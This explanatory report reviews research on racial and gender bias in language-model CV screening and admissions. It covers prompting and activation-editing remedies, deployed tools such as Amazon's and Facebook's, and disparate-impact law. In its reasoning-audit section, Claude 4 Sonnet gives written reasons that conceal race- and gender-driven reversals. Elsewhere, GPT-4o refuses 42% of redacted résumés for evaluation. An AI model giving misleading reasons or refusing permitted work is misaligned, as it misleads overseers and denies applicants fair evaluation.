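An employer who screens CVs with a language model can steer it in two ways without retraining it. Anyone can add instructions to the prompt, such as "ignore the applicant's gender". Someone with access to the model's weights can also edit its activations, the internal numbers H that it computes as it reads. Unlike redaction, both methods leave the text X unchanged, so they work only if the decision f(X) stops depending on the attribute A.

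### Dual Directional Prompting on one sentence

Li and colleagues turned their three conditions for an unbiased decision into a procedure they call Dual Directional Prompting. They tested it on WinoBias, a collection of more than 3,000 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. In one set the pronoun fits the stereotype (a nurse is "she"), and in the other it doesn't (a nurse is "he"). The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures the bias.

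For the earlier sentence about the driver and the teacher ("but she had an accident on the way"), the procedure has four steps:

1. Write two versions without a pronoun. In one the driver had the accident, and in the other the teacher did.
2. Ask the model which version is more likely in real life. It should pick the driver.
3. Put that answer at the start of the next prompt, and add that drivers and teachers are both equally likely to be male or female.
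4. Ask whom "she" refers to in the original sentence.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on sentences that, like this one, require some knowledge of the world.

| Model | Prompt | Anti-stereotypical | Stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Question only | 43.01 | 79.24 | 36.23 |
| GPT-3 | Dual Directional | 73.27 | 73.95 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | Question only | 62.96 | 94.03 | 31.07 |
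| GPT-3.5 | Dual Directional | 72.73 | 84.67 | 11.94 |
| Claude 2 | Question only | 67.57 | 92.13 | 24.56 |
| Claude 2 | Dual Directional | 74.08 | 75.17 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4 | Question only | 82.50 | 97.96 | 15.47 |
| GPT-4 | Dual Directional | 94.57 | 96.74 | 2.17 |

GPT-4's gap narrowed because the model got much better at the anti-stereotypical sentences. Claude 2's gap almost disappeared, but nearly three quarters of the change came from worse answers on the stereotypical sentences. Averaged over both sets, Claude 2 became about five points less accurate.

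The difference comes from step 3, where the model mostly repeats the answer to the genderless question already in its prompt. GPT-4's two answers agreed in 98 to 99% of cases and Claude 2's in about 95%, so the procedure nearly replaces the original question with the genderless one. GPT-4 answered about 96% of the genderless questions correctly, but Claude 2 only 76%. Claude 2 had been getting many stereotypical sentences right because the stereotype matched the correct answer, and removing gender took away that help. On sentences that grammar alone can resolve, Claude 2 lost 11 to 12 points of accuracy, although its gap there had been under 4 points.

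Li and colleagues also tested the two additions to GPT-4's prompt separately.

| Added to the question | Anti-stereotypical | Stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8 | 89.7 | 18.9 |
| Both occupations equally likely to be male or female | 71.6 | 90.0 | 18.3 |
| The model's answer to the genderless question | 92.0 | 96.7 | 4.8 |
| Both additions | 94.6 | 96.7 | 2.2 |

The plain question scores lower here than in the main results, so only comparisons within each table are reliable. The statement about equal numbers had almost no effect on its own. Nearly all of the improvement came from the genderless answer.

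Telling Claude 2 not to use gender information left a gap of 27.78 points, slightly more than with no instruction. When Li and colleagues added the statement about equal numbers, which had barely helped GPT-4, the gap fell to 4.16 points. In a test with GPT-3.5, they also varied how strongly the prompt countered the stereotype, up to telling the model to assume that all physicians are women. The weaker the prompt, the more errors GPT-3.5 made by relying on gender. This fits the earlier objection that the person writing a prompt has no way of knowing how much bias it needs to cancel.

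### What a BBQ score leaves untested

Each item in BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of a short story about two people from different groups and a question about them. The model can choose either person or "unknown". The story gives enough information to answer the question in the disambiguated items but not in the ambiguous ones, where "unknown" is correct.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on more than 16,000 disambiguated items. They first asked each question with the two groups replaced by "Person X" and "Person Y". They then put the model's answer before the original question, with an instruction not to use the social category. Accuracy rose from 68.36% to 97.58% on socio-economic status and from 74.17% to 97.67% on religion. Accuracy on age and nationality was already about 95% or higher. "Unknown" counts as an error on these items, so the low starting scores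 may partly reflect excessive caution about sensitive subjects as well as stereotyping.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found a trade-off between scores on the two halves of BBQ.

| Remedy | Ambiguous items | Disambiguated items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.50% | 91.18% |
| Dual Directional Prompting | 56.87% | 89.93% |
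| Asking the model to correct its own bias | 87.73% | 73.02% |
| Editing neurons | 74.46% | 88.95% |

A model that answers "unknown" more readily does better on one half and worse on the other. Dual Directional Prompting changed little in either direction, which suggests that its large gains with GPT-4 don't carry over to small models.

BBQ is still in use, and Anthropic included it among the bias tests in a system card from June 2026. But a high score is now weak evidence of how a model would behave in hiring. One reason is that the model can safely answer "unknown", an option that a recruiter choosing between two applicants doesn't have. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) removes that option from the ambiguous items, so GPT-5.2 and four other models must pick one of two people even though the story favours neither. This exposes any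 consistent preference.

The interface through which a model is run may also matter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) argues that a score obtained through a developer interface is a poor guide to the chatbot people use. Its BBQ test uses 200 of the 58,492 items, and only 13 of those are about age, so one changed answer moves the age score by almost 8 points.

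BBQ's more important limitation for redacted text is that its questions name the demographic groups. A model could answer every question correctly and still mark down a CV for listing a netball club.

### Instructions to ignore an attribute against redacted text

Two experiments from 2026 compare telling a model to ignore an attribute with removing the attribute from the text. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The overall score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was on average 0.16 points higher under female names. Telling the models to completely disregard the name and gender reduced this gap by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Removing the name reduced it by 0.135 points, most of the gap.

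The second result can't show how well redaction works when women's and men's résumés differ in content, as they do in practice. Only the name differed between the two versions, so removing it made the "male" and "female" prompts identical, and any remaining difference had to be noise. Redaction also had a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

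Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and one version with both redacted. They applied a stricter standard by measuring how far a model's answer to a full version was from its answer to the redacted one.

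The unit of these shifts is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". A shift of 1.34 logits turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%, and a shift of 3.85 turns it into 98%. If the chance of "yes" is already close to 0% or 100%, even a large shift may leave the model's answer unchanged.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
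| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Answer as if you did not know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full text followed by a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blind decisions, but the instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups. With the redacted copy in the prompt, those differences were no longer detectable. Both can happen if, for example, any mention of race makes a model more likely to say "yes" to everyone. The model then treats the groups alike but doesn't decide as it would from redacted text. Demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ A, permits this, but it doesn't meet the needs of an employer who wants the decision a blind reader would have made.

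Giving each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had produced from the redacted scenario did work. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and significant differences between groups disappeared. This is essentially step 3 of Dual Directional Prompting, and Li and colleagues had reported similar gains on a related set of decisions. However, it is unclear why the model needs to see the full text, since an employer who has the answer from the redacted scenario can simply use it.

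The models were less reliable when they had to arrange the blinding themselves. Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it sent. Qwen left them in 78% of its prompts.

### Anti-bias prompts in a realistic hiring task

An instruction that works in a test can also fail in use. Karvonen and Marks had models decide whether to offer interviews, using real résumés from information technology workers with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring. The main results average over all four.

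The instructions appeared to work with a simple prompt. Four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3) showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a real company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

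Asking those three models for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across the main tests, the gaps reached 12 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages in Meta's description about diversity were the cause, but deleting them made little difference. The same preferences appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

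Selectivity may explain part of the contrast between the simple and realistic prompts. The open models accepted between 86 and 95% of candidates with the simple prompt, while Mistral accepted only 40% with the realistic one. If a model accepts 95% of candidates from two equally large groups combined, the groups' acceptance rates can't differ by more than 10 points, and a weak preference may not show. The résumé audit in Sydney had the same weakness, since most of its models shortlisted everyone. An employer who tests a prompt should therefore make the model as selective as it will be in use.

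### Written reasons that leave out race and gender

Simply reading a model's explanations would not have revealed this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them in the conditions with significant gaps, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learnt through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it selected Black candidates and women for interviews at rates 10 to 11 points higher. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning acknowledged this for none of them.

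In one pair, the same military and government IT career appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model recommended interviewing Williams, with the explanation that the core skills would transfer to a private company. It recommended rejecting Baker, with the explanation that he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

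Some of the 63 reversals may be random. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, identical prompts received identical scores only 83% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. But random reversals would favour each group about equally often, so they can't explain a consistent gap of 10 points.

Models sometimes mention such influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions without appearing in the models' written reasoning. In the hiring task, the search set aside some significant effects of gender and race because the models had mentioned them. A mention of race in an explanation is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one is not evidence that race had no effect. Tan and colleagues also found in Singapore that requiring an explanation does not reliably reduce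 bias.

### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

Instead of asking the model to disregard race and gender, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations that represent them. They ran each open model on a separate set of synthetic scenarios and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction. They divided each number in it by that number's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. They then replaced each activation h with

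h − (u · h − b) u.

The product u · h is the position of h along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average is 5 for white people and 1 for Black people, then b = 3. Activations at 4.6 and 1.2 both move to 3, while the parts of h at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks applied this method, called affine editing, for race and gender together, at every layer and every word or word fragment.

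A simpler edit would move both activations to 0. In early trials this worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. Zero may be far from the values the model normally computes, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical values.

Unlike LEACE, affine editing doesn't guarantee that the groups' averages become equal. If the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, for example, the direction is proportional to (2, 1). The edit then leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8), which a linear probe could still use to detect race. The edit therefore has to be justified by its effect on decisions.

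On real résumés, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5, including with company descriptions and selective instructions. This is encouraging because the directions came from synthetic scenarios, and Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan (2025) in which a similar edit transferred poorly between prompts. The loss of general ability, measured by the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, varied by model.

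| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates are for the realistic prompt. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap and an equally large gender gap entirely by accepting more people would raise the overall rate by at most 12 points, but it rose by 13.5 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer would have to check both whether an edited model treats groups equally and how selective it is.

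The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders.

### A college on an anonymised résumé

To test a proxy as well, Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line stating that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown University and Emory University, in the same two cities, to signal a white one.

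With Meta's company description in the prompt, the models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges, despite the anti-bias instructions. Affine editing removed most of the difference.

A college indicates more than race. Karvonen and Marks chose institutions they considered broadly comparable, but acknowledge that prestige, region and academic focus could also contribute to the preference. Morehouse is a men's college, so it also indicates gender. The researchers' best evidence that race matters is that moving activations along the race direction reduced the preference, even though they had derived that direction from texts that didn't involve these colleges.

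This is good evidence that the models connect the colleges with race, but it doesn't show that race explains the whole preference. An edit at every layer might also weaken distinctions unrelated to race. Useful controls would be editing random directions, as Shao and colleagues did when they tested H-SAL, and comparing colleges that differ in prestige but have similar student bodies.

Like the netball penalty, the preference makes the groups' interview rates differ, whatever the reason for it. The reason matters for deciding whether the dependence is objectionable and for choosing a remedy, because an edit aimed at race won't remove a preference for a particular computer science department.

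### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

A model sometimes needs to recognise demographic attributes, for example to translate a name correctly or interpret a patient's symptoms. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether an edit can remove stereotypes without removing that ability. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a gender or race to 400 names, where there is a right answer, and to 41 occupations, where they treated an even distribution as ideal.

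They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked 100 features from each layer and set them to zero. One method, attribution, picked the features that contributed most to the model's answer. Another picked those whose activity correlated most strongly with a demographic group.

| Features removed, by attribution | Change in accuracy on names | Change in skew across occupations |
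|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Race | −2.1% | −34.2% |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on separate mechanisms. Their evidence for gender is weak because about 94% of the skew remained and most occupations didn't change, so recognition would be expected to survive. The result for race is more substantial, but it depended heavily on which features were removed. Removing only the features that both methods had picked could nearly double the racial skew, and removing one set chosen by correlation cut accuracy on names by 14.5%.

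When the model had to state the education an occupation requires, removing features by attribution instead raised the skew by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every occupation. Removing features by correlation lowered the skew by 30.7%. A developer who has found an edit that works for one attribute would have to search again for the next attribute.

Many of the influential features responded to formal, technical or academic language, not to words for demographic groups. The model's internal associations therefore also depended on proxies, which a search for explicitly demographic features would have missed.

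### Ignoring a stated attribute and not guessing it

Lin and colleagues distinguish two things people might want from a debiased model. In demographic-invariant generation, the model's output stays about the same when only the stated attribute changes, for example from "her mother" to "his mother". In stereotype-free inference, the model doesn't favor any group when the text doesn't specify the attribute. If a prompt mentions only a doctor, the model should give "man" and "woman" about the same probability.

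Their own remedy is to find neurons that contribute to one failure or the other, in the layer just before the model picks its next word, and hold them constant. In a version of WinoBias where the model fills in a missing pronoun, Llama-3.1-8B chose the stereotypical option 25.26 points more often than the other. Holding the neurons behind unequal guesses constant reduced this gap to 5.06 points. Doing the same to those behind unequal responses to stated groups reduced it to 1.02 points, so an edit designed for one problem can help with the other.

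A small gap can also be a sign that editing has damaged the model. When Lin and colleagues tested an earlier neuron-editing method on Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the gap to 0.25 points, but the edited model chose neither pronoun 13% of the time.

Stereotype-free inference is a questionable goal when the text contains information about the attribute. In the netball example, 89% of the applicants who list the club are women. A model that gave those applicants a 50% probability of being a woman would be wrong, though an employer may still prefer a model that doesn't infer gender.

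A model that met both standards could still make decisions that depend on gender. It might ignore "she" or "he" on a CV and give both genders the same probability when asked to guess the applicant's gender, yet still score CVs lower for mentioning the netball club and so select fewer women than men for interview.

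## Evidence from systems and records in real use

Evidence from real use comes from a handful of cases because organisations rarely allow the controlled changes possible in a laboratory, such as altering only one line of a résumé, and few publish their decisions together with the applicants' demographic attributes. The two cases with the best measurements of a deployed system don't involve text.

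### Applications to a master's programme

The most informative study of text, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), combines real applications with artificial bias. It started with 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20.

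The researchers treated these scores as the true label Y. They then made a biased copy by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to every man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same average from every woman's, with b between 0 and 2.5. Because they still had the original scores, they could check whether a model trained on the biased copy picked the wrong people, which an employer with only its own past decisions cannot do.

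The researchers turned the documents into text embeddings, numerical summaries that serve as H here, and left gender out of the inputs. For the redacted version, a language model neutralised names, pronouns, titles, family terms such as "daughter", and organisations such as sororities.

| What the classifier sees | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full documents | 0.996 |
| Embeddings of the redacted documents | 0.813 |
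| Scores on a written rubric | 0.617 |

A second embedding model gave 0.982 on the full documents, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

Isley and colleagues also prove when a model must pick up the bias. Suppose that the bias in the scores depends only on gender and not on anything else in the application, and that the model predicts the biased scores as well as H allows. Its prediction is then

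(best prediction of Y from H) − b + 2b × P(man | H).

Changing the explicit cues in an application from female to male therefore raises the prediction by 2b times the rise in P(man | H), on top of any effect the change would have with unbiased scores. In the full documents, the change raised that probability by 0.91 on average, so a bonus of one point adds about 1.8 points to the gap between the two versions, which is large given that most applicants score between 10 and 17. When the researchers admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the true scores of the admitted class also fell.

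Even with unbiased scores (b = 0), the model slightly favoured female versions, with an effect of −0.64 points. Isley and colleagues suspect that the embeddings miss relevant facts associated with gender, such as details of past grades, and that the model uses gender as a stand-in for them.

Redacted text passes this test automatically, because redaction makes both versions of an application identical. But by the same formula, the bias still widens the gap between the average predictions for the actual men and women in the pool. The gap grows by 2b times the difference in their average P(man | H), which is above zero whenever H contains any information about gender. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width and the groups are equally large, about 28% of the added gap remains after redaction at an AUC of 0.813, and about 4% at an AUC of 0.617.

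### Scoring against a written rubric

The 0.617 is the result for the remedy that Isley and colleagues propose. They build a summary that contains only what the admissions officers consider relevant, rather than removing gender from a rich summary of the text. Working with the officers, they wrote 396 items, of which 335 come from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. They include the grade in microeconomics, years of work in a given sector and the strength of a recommendation. A language model filled in the items for each applicant, and a regression predicted the score from them.

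Models based on the rubric showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped the gender cues. At every value of b, they admitted the classes with the most even gender balance and the highest true scores. The ordinary embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric did, but were worse at predicting the original scores.

Two other remedies did worse. Making every number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender pushed admissions towards demographic parity and produced a weaker class. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the model's slight preference for women. That preference had compensated for merits the embeddings missed, so qualified women lost places.

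The comparison gives the rubric an advantage because the researchers derived it from the officers' own scoring guide, revised it when a preliminary model disagreed sharply with the officers, and then judged it by how well it recovered the officers' scores. They repeated the test with first-year grades in core quantitative courses, which are less open to this objection, and the rubric again selected better students than the embeddings did. But that sample contained only admitted applicants who chose to enrol.

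A rubric also can't correct bias in how much weight a legitimate item gets. When the researchers gave the bonus to graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric models still passed the gender-swap test and admitted more women than the embedding models. But the quality of the classes they admitted declined as the bonus grew, and eventually fell below that of the embedding models. The rubric lists the applicant's major, so the model could learn the distorted preference directly.

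This is good evidence that real application text reveals gender even after careful redaction, and that a model can use that information to make unequal predictions. It isn't evidence of how biased real admissions are, because the researchers added the bias themselves. They found no significant gender gap in the officers' scores after accounting for the rubric items.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

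The best-known case from industry is much harder to assess. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars based on their résumés. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the company had noticed by 2015 that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool had learnt from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

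Amazon's automated hiring tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of certain women's colleges, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. Amazon abandoned the project by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

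This case does not prove that redaction fails, though people often cite it as proof. "Women's" is close to an explicit mention of gender, and the colleges are a proxy that anyone could spot. The relevant evidence would be how the tool behaved after the edit, but the public record contains only a worry about this and no measurement. There is no public dataset, no figure for the size of the penalty and no outside test. The later accounts all go back to Reuters, so they add no independent evidence. Bias may not have been the main reason for closing the project, since the tool was also returning results almost at random, according to the Reuters story as printed in Arab News (2018).

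The cause is also uncertain. The usual explanation is that past hiring was biased, but Isley and colleagues point out that a model can penalise "women's" even if every past decision was fair, if its data omit a job-relevant fact associated with gender.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), written for the Council of Europe, describes a similar case at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school's program for sorting applications learnt from earlier admissions and disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as staff had done before. This supports the claim that software copies past decisions, but doesn't show that it does so without access to demographic attributes.

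### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook provided a rare chance to compare a system with and without demographic inputs. Its Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list. To settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination, the company agreed in 2019 to offer a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new tool would ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and the "interested in" field. It matched people on their online behaviour rather than on text.

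Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, built lists of 10,000 people from public voter records and gave the same lists to both tools. To measure gender, they ran real advertisements and recorded who saw them. Facebook doesn't report race, so they estimated how many voters from large lists of Black and white North Carolinians were in each audience.

| List given to the tool | Measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
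|---|---|---|---|
| Only women | Women among people reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Only men | Men among people reached | over 99% | over 95% |
| Only Black voters | Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Only Black voters | White voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |

Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the result. The researchers also imitated an employer looking for people like its current staff, using a list of Facebook employees. The Special Ad audience was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random American phone numbers.

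The figures for gender are strong evidence, because the advertisement was the same and only the list and the tool varied. The figures for race are only suggestive, because most people in the audiences were not in the voter records. Facebook's delivery system also added a skew. With the same target audience, 66% of the people who saw an advertisement for jobs in artificial intelligence were men, while 72% of those who saw one for supermarket jobs were women.

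This assumes that Facebook removed the inputs. Sapiezynski and colleagues believed that it had, but the American government later alleged that the algorithm considered race, religion and sex when it looked for similar users. The Justice Department's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, from June 2022, describes the complaint. Meta, as the company is now called, settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. If it is true of the modified tool, some of the remaining skew did not come from proxies.

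Under the settlement, Meta stopped using the tool for housing advertisements and paid a penalty of $115,054. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* lists the other main remedy, a Variance Reduction System meant to narrow the difference between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who see the advertisement. An outside firm checked the system's results against agreed targets. This settlement regulated the algorithm's output rather than its inputs, which the first settlement had covered.

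### A hiring tool that passes in aggregate

The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that went through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, so here too the input was not text. For each position, the vendor trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It also aimed to remove bias from each model before use.

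Under American guidelines, a selection process has an adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The study applied this test first to all applications together and then to each position with enough applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact |
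|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

Every group passes comfortably in aggregate, but about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the model had an adverse impact on Black applicants. This is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers corrected for testing hundreds of positions, and the same test flagged almost no positions for white applicants.

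In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains the difference using a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The same cancelling occurred in the controlled résumé audits. But an average can also hide a gap without any cancelling. Suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. It recommends 58 people from each group for each of nine jobs, but 30 Black and 58 white applicants for the tenth. The overall recommendation rates are 55.2% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.95, although the ratio for the tenth job is 0.52.

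A tool can therefore pass or fail an audit depending on which figure the auditor reports. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's official example appears to pool data from different positions and even different employers.

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups, so their race is unknown. The researchers expect that this missing data makes them overlook some affected positions. It could also distort the rates if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased (Stanford University, 2026).

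### The same rates from different causes

It is difficult to tell from records alone which part of a CV affected a decision. In the netball example, the employer marked down an irrelevant hobby, and as a result 38% of women and 48.5% of men got an interview. An employer who ignored hobbies and interviewed everyone with a necessary certificate would produce the same rates if 38% of the women and 48.5% of the men held one. Reading the CVs would help, but if few netball players had the certificate, the hobby and the certificate would predict the decisions almost equally well. Someone would then have to change one and keep the other fixed to find out which affected the decisions.

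Comparing equally qualified people instead requires a measure of qualification. Bommasani and colleagues had none, so they could not tell whether the applicants the vendor's models rejected would have done the job well. Past evaluations may contain the bias being studied, and employers have job performance records only for people they hired. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a bias of known size, but their results therefore don't show how large the real bias is.

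### What the law asks of neutral criteria

American law has a way of proceeding despite this uncertainty. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, applies not only to intentional discrimination but also to neutral practices that have a disparate impact. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report, sets out the traditional steps:

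1. The applicant shows a significant statistical disparity and the specific practice that causes it.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

An employer cannot rebut the first step by proving that its software never received anyone's race. But a disparity alone does not prove a violation, because the practice may be justified, so the vendor's results would only be grounds for an investigation.

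The federal government no longer accepts this reading. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that, in the department's view, the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. If that view prevails, leaving A out of a model will be a much stronger defence than it has been.

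For now the statute is unchanged. The DOJ opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. But the agencies are acting on it or on similar views. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

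European Union directives on race (2000) and on sex in employment (2006) define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral criterion that puts members of one group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Intent doesn't matter, and the directives set no four-fifths threshold. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, an employer trains a model to find staff who are rarely late, but people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, so traffic jams delay them more. The model could put them at a disadvantage without any information about their origin.

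Correcting such an effect usually requires using A somewhere, which the law also limits. Title VII generally forbids setting a different threshold for each group. Isley and colleagues think an admissions model probably cannot lawfully include gender as an input, and that even removing gender information from embeddings might count as illegal "balancing", because the removal pushes admissions towards fixed proportions. The EEOC has also rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. EU law allows positive action within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented.
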